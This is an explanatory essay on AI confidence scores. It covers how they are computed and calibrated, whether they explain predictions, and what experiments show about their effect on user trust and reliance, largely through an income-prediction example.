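# Confidence scores as explanations: user trust and stability under small input changes

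## What a displayed confidence score is

A confidence score is a number an AI system attaches to one answer to indicate how likely that answer is to be right. The score is usually shown as a percentage, beside answers such as plant identifications, readings of skin photographs and chatbot replies. Designers add it to help people decide which answers to accept and which to check.

A system predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For a 50-year-old married manager who works 40 hours a week, it predicts "over $50,000" and shows "90% confident". If someone changes the hours to 41, the prediction stays the same but the displayed confidence drops to 77%. These percentages are hypothetical, but the task comes from a published study. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) built it from 1994 US census data and gave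 participants the same kind of record that the model used, with eight attributes such as age, occupation and marital status.

One extra hour of work is almost no evidence about whether somebody earns over $50,000, yet the stated chance of error rose from 10% to 23%. A user who saw only the first screen would feel surer of the prediction than one who saw only the second, and neither would know how much a small change in the input can change the score. Does the score explain anything about the prediction? If it makes people trust the system more, is that trust justified?

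### From internal scores to a percentage

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as over or under $50,000. Developers train it on examples with known answers. For a new input it computes one raw score per class, which researchers call a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so they do not yet look like probabilities. Neural networks typically convert them with the softmax function, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability for class k is

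$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest result, and that result is the confidence score.

With two classes the formula gets simpler. Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of the first logit leaves only the difference between the two:

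$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = z_1 - z_2$$

Here m is the margin between the two classes, the logit for "over $50,000" minus the logit for the other class. At m = 0 the classes tie at 50%, so the score for whichever class is ahead always lies between 50% and 100%. Suppose the original record gives m = 2.2. Then e^(−2.2) is about 0.111, and p = 1/1.111, or 0.90. If the extra hour lowers the margin to 1.2, then e^(−1.2) is about 0.301, and p = 1/1.301, or 0.77. The prediction would flip only if the margin fell below zero, so the score can change while the prediction stays the same. Why such a small edit would lower the margin by a whole unit depends on how the classifier combines its inputs.

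The extra hour is an example of a perturbation, a small change to an input, such as faint image noise or a rewording. A score is stable if it stays nearly the same when the input changes in ways that do not affect the right answer, and the score in the income case is not stable. Scores are calibrated if they match outcomes, so that answers scored 90% are right 90% of the time. Softmax does not guarantee calibration, because it turns any logits into numbers that add up to 1, so someone still has to compare the scores with known answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for their income models and found a close match.

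### Other places the number can come from

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer several different numbers for the same answer. They write text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used these token probabilities to put the income question to 17 models, with records from the 2018 American Community Survey, a sample survey by the US Census Bureau, written out as short sentences. They offered two answers, labelled A and B, and took the probability of one letter as a share of the two:

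$$r = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Because language models tend to favour one position in a list, they ran each question in both orders and averaged.

The score for a longer answer has to combine many token probabilities. One way is to take their geometric mean, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes as the exponential of the average log probability. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would score about 0.71. This score measures how probable the wording was, which is only loosely related to the chance that the answer is true, so a correct answer in unusual phrasing can score low.

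Verbalized confidence is a score that the model writes out when asked how sure it is. Cruz and colleagues also tested this method, asking the same models for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the person earned over $50,000. For GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, the average gap between scores and outcomes was 0.24 with token probabilities and 0.05 with written ones. For one version of Meta's Llama 3 70B, however, the gap was larger with written probabilities, at 0.27 compared with 0.20. These are old models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that the same model can give quite different confidence scores depending on how a developer asks for them.

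A developer can also put the same question to a model many times, with some randomness in the replies, and use the share that give the most common answer as the score. Eight matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.8. Full agreement does not mean certainty, because a model may repeat the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked each answer to 100 trivia questions against three further replies, for two model families. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three further replies matched the wrong answer. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors. Verbalized confidence did better on these questions, scoring a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 77% to 79% for agreement. These percentages are rough because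 there were so few errors.

A vote share looks similar but is the percentage of models in a group, or of human experts, that give the same answer. Converting "9 of 10 models agree" into a chance of being right would require knowing how accurate the models are and how often they are wrong on the same cases.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists two further sources of confidence scores for language models. One is a second model trained to predict whether the first is right. The other is the first model's internal states, read for instance by a small classifier. A score from any of these sources can appear on screen as "90%", and the user generally can't tell which source produced it.

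### One answer and the whole system

A confidence score applies to a single answer, whereas accuracy describes a system's record over many. The full income model of Zhang and colleagues was correct for 84% of the people in a test set, but its confidence score for an individual could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, illustrates the difference with a plant-identification app, where "Poison oak (80%)" refers to one photograph and "categorizes images with 80% confidence on average" describes the app as a whole.

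Accuracy also depends on which cases are in the sample. In the experiment, the income model was right only 75% of the time because the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from each confidence level, which gave them more hard cases than usual.

A confidence score for each case might identify weak answers, which an overall figure cannot do, but it is not always reliable. The skin-cancer classifier used in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) was right on 12 of 15 test images. In one of its three errors, it labelled a cancer benign with a raw confidence of 0.94.

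### Display formats

The same score can reach the user in several forms. In the income case they differ in how much of the drop remains visible:

| Format | Display at 0.90 | Display at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 90% confident | 77% confident |
| Frequency | Correct 9 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one | Correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one |
| Category, if "high" starts at 80% | High confidence | Medium confidence |
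| Category, if "high" starts at 75% | High confidence | High confidence |
| Ranked list | Over $50,000, then under | Over $50,000, then under |

A bare percentage is unclear unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of, a problem that predates AI. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like tomorrow's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading, but in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. A few people thought it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

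Chatbot users show similar confusion about what a score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users about displays such as "85%". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the portion of the reply that was accurate, or the portion that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between readings during one interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but the assumption that the system has already checked is worrying because it gives users a reason not to look for the errors the score is meant to warn them about.

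The frequency format at least refers to a group, "individuals similar to this one", but it doesn't define "similar". A reader will probably picture other married managers of about fifty. But calibration supports a claim only about the group of people who get roughly the same score from the model, and they may have little else in common.

Even so, the wording may help. Cao and colleagues had 50 people judge skin images with the classifier's advice and showed them either no confidence information, a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a frequency sentence. People who disagreed with the classifier switched to its answer more often when its confidence was higher, but only if they saw the frequency sentence. The sample was small for a comparison of four conditions. The frequency sentence also gave both how many of 100 similar images would get the label and how many of those labels would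 be right, so the effect is hard to attribute to the format alone.

When confidence is shown as "high", "medium" or "low", the designer picks the cutoffs and the reader has to guess them. Words for probability can have very broad meanings. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a compilation of design guidance, still leans towards categories except where people expect statistics. It also advises designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them. This is sensible, but it can be difficult because confidence values can come from many sources.

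A ranked list of likely answers shows their order but not how far apart their scores are. It can be useful when a photograph might show any of several plants. When there are only two classes, the list adds nothing to the prediction.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study how these displays affect people often use "trust" to mean both an attitude and a behavior. Trust proper is the attitude, a user's expectation that the system will be right, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Accepting or following the system's answer is a behavior called reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that confusing the two may be one reason experiments on AI and trust seem to contradict each other. They cite two experiments that both reported their results as trust, though one counted how often people followed a machine's prediction and the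 other gave people a survey scale.

The income experiment's results are also about reliance, in the sense above, although Zhang and colleagues call it "trust". They measured it partly by the switch percentage, which is how often users who disagree with the system change to its answer. They chose a behavioural measure because earlier work had suggested that people's reports of their own trust poorly predict what they do.

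Trust and reliance do not always match. Scharowski and colleagues cite a study in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as bad at mathematics but used it anyway because nobody was available to help at two in the morning.

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so more trust or more reliance is not good in itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. If a user of the income system accepts a prediction at 90% confidence but would overrule the same prediction at 77%, only one of those choices can be appropriate, because the income being predicted is the same both times.

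## Whether a confidence score is an explanation

People often mention how sure they were when they explain a decision. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, argue from this habit that a confidence score is a kind of explanation. They discuss systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. In their view, the score explains part of why the system gave its answer, namely that it was confident. They compare this to a doctor who explains a choice of treatment by citing confidence in the diagnosis, given the patient's symptoms and test results.

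Dorsch and Moll don't think a score is enough by itself. They imagine two hikers who disagree at a crossroads in the mountains. One knows the terrain, and the other knows only how to use the navigation equipment. Before following the other's advice, the hiker who knows the terrain would want to know the reasons for it, how it would change if circumstances were different, and how confident the other hiker is. Dorsch and Moll therefore propose that systems supply reasons, counterfactuals (what the prediction would be if some fact were different) and confidence. In the income case the result might read: "Over $50,000 (90% confident), because this person is a married manager. If this person were unmarried, the prediction would be under $50,000 (60% confident)." They accept that this works only if the system's predictions can be explained in human terms and reliable scores are available.

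### What the score leaves out

In the doctor example, confidence in the diagnosis explains a separate decision, the treatment. The symptoms and test results explain the diagnosis itself. A classifier's score expresses confidence in the same answer it is meant to explain. The answer and the score both come from the margin m, whose sign gives the answer and whose size gives the score. Saying "It predicted over $50,000 because it was 90% confident" therefore amounts to saying "the margin was positive because it was 2.2".

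A confidence score can explain a step taken after the prediction. If a bank sends every case scoring below 80% to a member of staff, a score of 77% explains why a case went there, but not why the model made its prediction.

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) calls confidence scores "just another model output" and points out that users may want to know why the model is confident. The score doesn't show which features of the case led to it. Two people could both get 90%, one mainly because of occupation and the other mainly because of education, and the display would look the same.

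Dorsch and Moll concede that confidence does "not reveal how the model yielded its prediction". They reply that an account of the mechanism is useful to developers but of little use to most other people, who drive cars without knowing how the engine works. This is a fair point about mechanisms, but an explanation doesn't have to describe one. A doctor who says "the rash is ring-shaped" explains the diagnosis by naming something about the patient that made a difference to it. A confidence score of 90% doesn't identify anything about the patient that did so.

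Explanations are also judged partly by whether they make a system seem trustworthy. A confidence score may do well by that standard, but so might a five-star rating of the system, which doesn't explain any of its answers.

An explanation that justifies a prediction may not account for its confidence score. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) study explanations made up of features that guarantee the predicted class whatever values the other features take. No feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. Suppose that being married and a manager adds 2.0 to the margin in the income model. Education can change the margin by up to 0.6 either way, and all other features together by up to 1.2. A married manager then has a margin of at least 2.0 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.2, which guarantees the prediction "over $50,000". But a margin of 0.2 gives a score of only 55%,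 far below the 90% on the screen. If this person's education adds 0.4, including it in the explanation raises the lowest possible margin to 1.2 and the lowest possible score to 77%.

Chagas and colleagues compute this lowest score and search for explanations that guarantee a minimum chosen by the user. They tested the method on boosted trees, classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Ordinary explanations often guaranteed a much lower score than the explained case had received, and explanations that met the chosen minimum were only modestly longer. Users who ask why the model gave an answer may therefore need a different explanation from those who ask why its confidence was 90%.

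Naming features may not explain a classification either. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff rejects the common view that explanation methods of this general kind show a model's reasons for its classifications.

### The argument from expert testimony

Dorsch and Moll have a second argument, which is about what the user should believe. An expert's confidence in a claim is normally a good reason to believe it, and they treat the model as an expert. The idea comes from philosophical work on how people can know things by relying on others. Applied to an AI system, the argument runs roughly as follows:

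1. If a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson has good reasons to believe the claim.
2. An expert's confidence in a claim is normally a good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons for it.
3. The AI system is an expert on the question, and its score expresses its confidence.
4. So a high score gives the user a good reason to believe the answer.

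The first premise, from Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), is that it can be rational to rely on experts without having their evidence. Hardwig, for example, believes that smoking causes lung cancer without personally having the evidence. Nobody has the time or training to check everything they believe, so if relying on experts were irrational, Hardwig argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be too. The premise seems right, and it holds even for a layperson who couldn't understand the expert's evidence.

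The second premise is weaker. Hardwig's argument relies on the expert having carried out a proper inquiry, not on the expert's stated confidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Stated confidence isn't on the list. The closest thing Goldman discusses is a quick, smooth delivery, which is a poor guide because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. A track record may be the best evidence of the five.

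Whether an AI system is an expert depends on the definition. Goldman requires a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to use them to answer new questions. A classifier that does well on new cases arguably has something like that skill. Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. For a confidence score, the obvious candidates are the people who compared the system's scores with known outcomes. But their evidence is about the system, and they may know nothing about the person whose income it is predicting.

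That evidence can replace the assumption that confidence shows good reasons. Goldman uses a standard rule of probability, on which a report supports a claim to the extent that the report is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. For a displayed score of 90%, the ratio to check is

$$\frac{P(\text{score is 90\%} \mid \text{answer is right})}{P(\text{score is 90\%} \mid \text{answer is wrong})}$$

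Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 cases, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. It shows 90% on 36 of the 80 right answers (45%) and on 4 of the 20 wrong ones (20%), so a right answer is 2.25 times as likely as a wrong one to get that score. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 gives 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of being right. If the system instead showed 90% on 9 of the 20 wrong answers, right and wrong answers would be equally likely to get that score, and seeing it would leave the chance of a right answer at 80%.

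So the argument can work when someone has checked the scores, but it shows only that the user has a reason to believe the answer. Goldman distinguishes an expert's own reasons for a claim from a layperson's reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. A score can give the user the layperson's kind of reason, but not the expert's reasons, which an explanation of the answer would have to include.

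### Explaining, justifying and reporting reliability

Explaining an answer means naming something that affected which answer the system gave. Justifying belief in the answer means giving the user a good reason to think it is right. Reporting reliability means stating how often answers like it turn out right. People can easily confuse these because a human expert often does all three in a single sentence.

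An accurate confidence score can help justify belief in a system's output without explaining it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes Durán and Jongsma's view that a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because a reliable system recommended it. If the system also shows a score of 95%, and tests have found such scores to be accurate for similar patients, the score indicates how reliable the recommendation is and helps to justify belief in the dose. But it doesn't show whether the dose depended on the patient's weight or kidney function.

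A plant app could instead give a reason and no score: "Poison oak, because the leaves grow in threes." If the app really used this feature, it has explained its answer. The user can also check the leaves. But other plants have leaves in threes too, and the user can't tell from the reason how often the app confuses them with poison oak.

As a third case, suppose a pathologist makes the same diagnoses from a set of files in either of two fonts, but is 90% sure of them in one font and 77% sure in the other. The diagnoses are right equally often in both fonts, so at least one figure is wrong for this set. If the pathologist explains the 90% by pointing to the shape of the cells, the explanation is incomplete, because the font mattered too. A patient who learned this would have less reason to rely on the stated figure, but could still accept the diagnosis if the pathologist had a good record.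 The income classifier raises much the same problem when one extra hour of work lowers its confidence from 90% to 77%.

A confidence score can indicate how reliable an answer is if somebody has checked such scores against outcomes in similar cases. It can help justify believing the answer if the user also has reason to think the check applies. It can't explain the answer unless it comes with a reason, but it can add to an explanation by showing how strongly the system favoured the answer.

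Justified belief in an answer doesn't settle whether an organisation should use the system. Buijsman argues that accuracy alone doesn't secure good decisions, because people make the final decision. In one experiment Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the advice, because they mostly kept their own answers when the advice differed. Buijsman proposes that the person should be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the AI system's part in it.

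### Explaining the score itself

If a score is another output, a system can explain it as well. Le and colleagues did this by searching for changes to a person's record that would alter the score and leave the predicted class the same. To find a lower score, their method solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x-x' \rVert_{1,w} + |U(x')-T| \quad \text{subject to } U(x')<T$$

with the further condition that the class stays the same. Here x is the original record, x′ the altered one, U the confidence score and T a threshold that the user picks. The first term keeps the change small, using weights w so that features with different typical spreads are comparable. The second keeps the new score close to the threshold.

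*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same experiment, gives an example. The model predicted that a 34-year-old divorced or widowed service worker earned less than $50,000, with a score of 91.5%. Changing the marital status to "married" lowered the score to 43.6% but didn't change the prediction. Each score is the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, not the probability of the predicted class, so 91.5% corresponds to a probability of about 96%, and 43.6% to about 72%. A user who didn't know this could reasonably take 43.6% to mean that the prediction was probably wrong.

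Unlike the original score, the drop shows that the model relied heavily on marital status for this person, and the user can then consider whether it should have. Marital status plausibly bears on the prediction because it is associated with income in the data, so the score should change somewhat when marital status does. A score is sensitive if it changes when the answer, or a fact that bears on it, changes. A score that stayed at 91.5% for every possible record would be perfectly stable but useless. The comparison describes only the model, however, and doesn't imply that getting married would raise this person's pay.

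Le and colleagues tested these explanations on 180 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's crowdworking site. Half worked with the income model and half with a model that predicted whether employees would leave a company. Both models were logistic regressions, classifiers whose margin is a weighted sum of the features. In each half, 30 people saw a table of altered records with their scores, 30 saw a graph of how the score changed with one feature, and 30 saw no explanation. Participants then answered ten questions about which of three people would get the highest confidence score. They gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and scored zero for "not enough information". Afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire.

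People who saw explanations did better on the questions and reported more trust. The effect sizes below compare each of these groups with the group that saw no explanation. An effect size of 0 means no difference, and 1 would mean that everyone who saw the explanation scored higher than everyone who didn't.

| Task and format | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Income, table | 0.41 | 0.21 |
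| Income, graph | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Employees leaving, table | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Employees leaving, graph | 0.87 | 0.43 |

The gains in understanding are large but unsurprising, since the questions were about confidence scores and the comparison group never saw any. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much an explained score improves on a plain one. The trust results are less secure than they look. Le and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for all four, but with 30 people in each group an effect of 0.21 would give a p-value of roughly 0.16. They may have counted the questionnaire's eight items as separate observations. Dorsch and Moll cite this experiment as evidence that such explanations improve accuracy and raise the switch percentage, but it measured neither, because participants predicted the model's scores and never judged anybody's income.

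Participants' written comments show how people misread the explanations. In the employee task, lower daily pay always meant a higher score for leaving. One participant saw an example with a daily rate of 400 and chose the employee whose rate of 247 was closest to that, over those on 200 and 201. Others refused to apply a pattern shown for a sales representative to a laboratory technician. Le and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the tables, because the pattern did hold for both jobs. But it might not hold in a more complicated model, and the participants could not tell which kind of model they had.

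### What scores and feature explanations each add

*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025) comes closer to separating the effects of a score from those of an explanation. Its 112 participants predicted whether someone earned over $100,000, the old threshold adjusted for inflation. Each gave an answer, saw the model's advice and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw its confidence score. A third saw both of these and the model's recall for each class, which is the share of people in that class whom the model correctly identifies. The fourth saw all of this plus charts of how much each feature had influenced the prediction and how much it mattered to the model overall.

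The model was right on 75% of the cases. Participants' final accuracy was significantly above 75% in all three groups that saw confidence scores, and adding feature charts did not raise it further. Papantonis and Belle conclude that scores were enough to improve accuracy. This conclusion may be too strong, because people who saw only the prediction improved on their first answers more than any other group, though they had started from a lower level. Advice helped mainly when the participant was unsure and the model was confident.

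The feature charts improved understanding. In a test at the end, 64.3% of those who had seen the charts correctly identified which feature had mattered most for a particular person, compared with nobody in the other three groups. That result comes from a single question, but the same group also did better at working out which changes would reverse a prediction and at guessing the model's predictions for new people. Scores alone brought no measurable improvement on any of these, as one would expect if a score indicates reliability without explaining the answer.

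But understanding the model didn't help people catch its mistakes. All four groups were about equally good at judging whether a given prediction was correct. People also didn't have a good sense of how much they understood. Those who had seen only predictions rated their understanding about as highly as those who had seen the charts.

Participants used the recall figures somewhat like a track record for the model. When they were unsure and the model confidently predicted an income under $100,000, those who knew that its recall for that group was 91% switched to its prediction in 89% of cases, compared with 60% for those who saw only the confidence score. When the model confidently predicted an income over $100,000, where its recall was poor, the rates were 41% and 57%. These percentages come from few trials, and Papantonis and Belle present them as a pattern to investigate. Recall is also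 an awkward figure for this purpose because it measures how often the model correctly classifies people whose income group is already known, whereas a user deciding whether to accept a prediction needs to know how often predictions of that kind are right.

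## Whether showing confidence raises trust

Researchers studying whether confidence scores raise trust measure users' stated trust and overall reliance. They also measure the accuracy of users' final decisions and whether reliance rises with the score, so that users follow answers marked 95% more often than answers marked 60%.

Any of these four outcomes can change without the others. Suppose people who see no scores switch to the income system's answer in 50% of their disagreements with it, while people who see scores switch in 30% of disagreements where the score is low and 70% where it is high. If low and high scores are equally common in these disagreements, both groups switch 50% of the time overall, even though the scores have changed which answers people follow. Whether their decisions improve depends on who was right in each disagreement, and a questionnaire might not detect any of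 these changes.

Some experiments show confidence scores to one group and not to another. Others show everyone a score and compare high scores with low ones, which can't test whether showing scores raises trust. If people follow answers marked 95% more often than answers marked 60%, the high scores may have raised reliance or the low scores may have lowered it, and telling which happened requires a group that saw no scores.

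### How often people follow the system

The income experiment by Zhang and colleagues had such a group. Its 72 participants, recruited from Amazon's crowdworking site, each judged 40 people's incomes after 20 practice cases. To help them do the task better, the researchers showed beside each attribute how many people out of ten with that attribute earned over $50,000. Participants made their own prediction, saw some information about the model's prediction, and then chose one of the two as their final answer. They gained 5 cents if it was right and lost 2 cents if it was wrong, and they learned which it was after every case.

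The researchers varied three things, making eight conditions with nine people in each. Half the participants saw a confidence score, written as a frequency ("correct 9 times out of 10"). Half saw the model's prediction, while the other half had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing the prediction. Half worked with a model that they knew had no information about marital status.

The switch percentage normally counts only cases where participants disagreed with the model's prediction. Participants who couldn't see the prediction didn't know whether they disagreed, so their switch percentage is the share of all cases they handed over to the model.

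People who saw scores had a higher switch percentage, F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035. Each condition had only nine people, but this test compares all 36 people who saw scores with all 36 who didn't. The difference was about half a standard deviation (the typical spread between people), with a 95% interval from roughly 0.04 to 1 standard deviation. So scores probably raised reliance in this experiment, but the increase could have been tiny or large.

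Neither hiding the prediction nor leaving out marital status detectably changed the switch percentage. Participants' behaviour was reasonable in the second case, since the model without marital status was right 83% of the time in testing and the full model 84%.

The size of the increase also depends on which scores people see. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band between 50% and 100%, and the increase came mainly from cases above 80%. Displaying scores might therefore increase reliance more if most of them are high, and might leave it unchanged or reduce it if most are low.

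In a smaller study, clinicians' agreement with an AI system did not increase when they saw its probabilities. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, judge breast images with a system that labelled each one healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians at first saw only the label, and in the next round also saw a probability for each of the three labels. Their average agreement with the system fell by 0.05 on a 5-point scale, which was not statistically significant (p = .48). But every clinician went through the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have hidden an effect of the probabilities.

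### Following high scores more than low ones

Zhang and colleagues have much stronger evidence that people use scores to choose which answers to follow. Without scores, participants switched about equally often whether the model was sure or unsure. With scores, they switched far more often when the score was above 80%. They differed little from the group without scores between 60% and 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less below 60%. This pattern was statistically significant (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). The evidence is stronger than for overall reliance because each participant judged eight cases in every band, so the test largely compares each person's choices across bands.

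In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether feature explanations would have the same effect. Nine new participants saw a bar for each attribute showing how much it had raised or lowered the prediction, but no confidence score. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen scores and one that had seen only predictions. At every confidence level, the switch percentage was about the same with the bars as without them.

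Zhang and colleagues' study is weak evidence that explanations don't help, because with only nine people per group it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some of the reported p-values also look too small. The paper gives p < .001 for the difference between the score group and the explanation group, but the overall test of all three groups, with 27 people, gave F(2,24) = 4.17, p = .028. Given that result, comparing any two groups with their method could not produce a p-value much below .02. They may have counted each person's five confidence bands as separate observations.

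A much larger experiment found that the level of the score hardly affected what people did. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked 1,224 people to predict whether real speed daters wanted to see their dates again. Everyone saw a model's prediction with a score, so the experiment compared high scores with low ones. Half the people saw only scores between 50% and 80%, and the other half saw only scores between 80% and 100%. The researchers also told people that the model had been right on either 60% or 90% of earlier cases. After judging 20 cases, people learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them, and then judged 20 more.

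In the second half, all the groups saw the same 20 predictions. The table gives the effect of each kind of information in standard deviations:

| Outcome | High scores rather than low | Stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% | Observed accuracy of 95% rather than 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the prediction is right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Switching to the model's answer | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
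| Agreement of final answers with the model | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Stated trust in the model | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

People who were shown high confidence scores thought the predictions were more likely to be right, but they didn't follow them more often. The model's record on the first 20 cases mattered far more. It probably mattered too much, since 20 cases are a small sample and everyone saw the same 20 predictions in the second half, 16 of which were right. People who had seen the model get 95% of the first cases right followed these predictions more often than people who had seen it get 55% right.

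Scores affected switching more clearly in one experiment than in the other. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate, so a score has more influence when it is the only information about performance. This can't fully explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues told participants how accurate the model had been in practice and gave them feedback after every case.

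The range of scores is a more likely reason. Each person in the income experiment saw scores from 50% to 100% and could treat the high ones differently from the low ones. In the dating experiment, somebody who saw only scores above 80% had no low scores to compare them with. The wording also differed, because Zhang and colleagues used the frequency sentence while Rechkemmer and Yin showed a decimal with a percentage to explain it. In Cao and colleagues' skin-image experiment, the frequency sentence was the only format that made switching rise with the score.

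Rechkemmer and Yin also raise the simpler possibility that people switch only when their belief in the model's answer passes some threshold. In the first half of the experiment, for the model that was right 55% of the time, high scores raised average belief by 7.2 percentage points. That rise would change few decisions if most people were well above or below their threshold. People also had little reason to watch the scores closely, because for three of the four models, the scores were only weakly related to whether the predictions were right.

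Scores had little visible influence in a more natural setting as well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and short explanations, and then chose a final answer. Across 1,440 of these decisions, they report that confidence was "not a strong predictor" of whether teams switched answers.

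One of the researchers also watched recordings of the matches and noted what teams cited when they changed an answer. Teams mostly cited their own knowledge or agreement between the two systems. They relied on the scores in only about 2% of these decisions. In one case, one system gave the team's own answer with 95% confidence and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The team chose the 80% answer because its explanation quoted the question, and that answer was right.

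The players had good reason to be careful. Different people had built the AI systems, so 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another, and when humans and AI disagreed, choosing by confidence did little better than chance. But the evidence about score-based choices is thin, since the detailed results imply that teams relied on scores only about eleven times and were right six times. Every team also saw the scores, so the tournament doesn't show what happens without them. A score might also influence people who never mention it.

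Players could also silence an AI teammate on questions where it was allowed to answer alone. Its recent accuracy best predicted whether they silenced it. One system interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered, with 90% confidence, "Willy Wonka". The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to silence the system. As in the dating experiment, people seem to give more weight to a system's visible record than to its confidence scores.

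Physicians responded to scores in a less straightforward way. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, and it came with a randomly chosen confidence score between 65% and 94%. Some physicians saw boxes around the important parts of the X-ray, while others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw examples. When it was wrong, both groups made the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time.

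With correct advice, non-radiologists benefited more from boxes than from examples only when the score was high, and radiologists only when it was low. The explanations may have caused this difference, rather than how each group uses scores, because the researchers drew the boxes more precisely and chose more typical examples when the score was high. The experiment also can't show the effect of adding scores, because all the physicians saw them.

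### What people say about their trust

There is little questionnaire evidence that showing a confidence score makes people trust a system more. The best test is *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), in which 201 people identified plants and animals in 32 photographs, first alone and then with the AI's ranked list of suggested labels. About half also saw a probability and a coloured bar beside each label. Afterwards, both groups rated the AI's trustworthiness at an average of 3.5 out of 5. With about 100 people in each group, a true difference of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely.

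Clinicians' trust in the breast-imaging system barely changed when Rezaeian and colleagues added probabilities, falling by 0.05 on a 5-point scale (p = .54). But they rated its accuracy 0.32 points lower (p = .011). Some scores could plausibly lower people's opinion of a system, because "benign, 60%" indicates a large chance of error that the label "benign" alone doesn't show. The rounds were in a fixed order, so this result is uncertain too.

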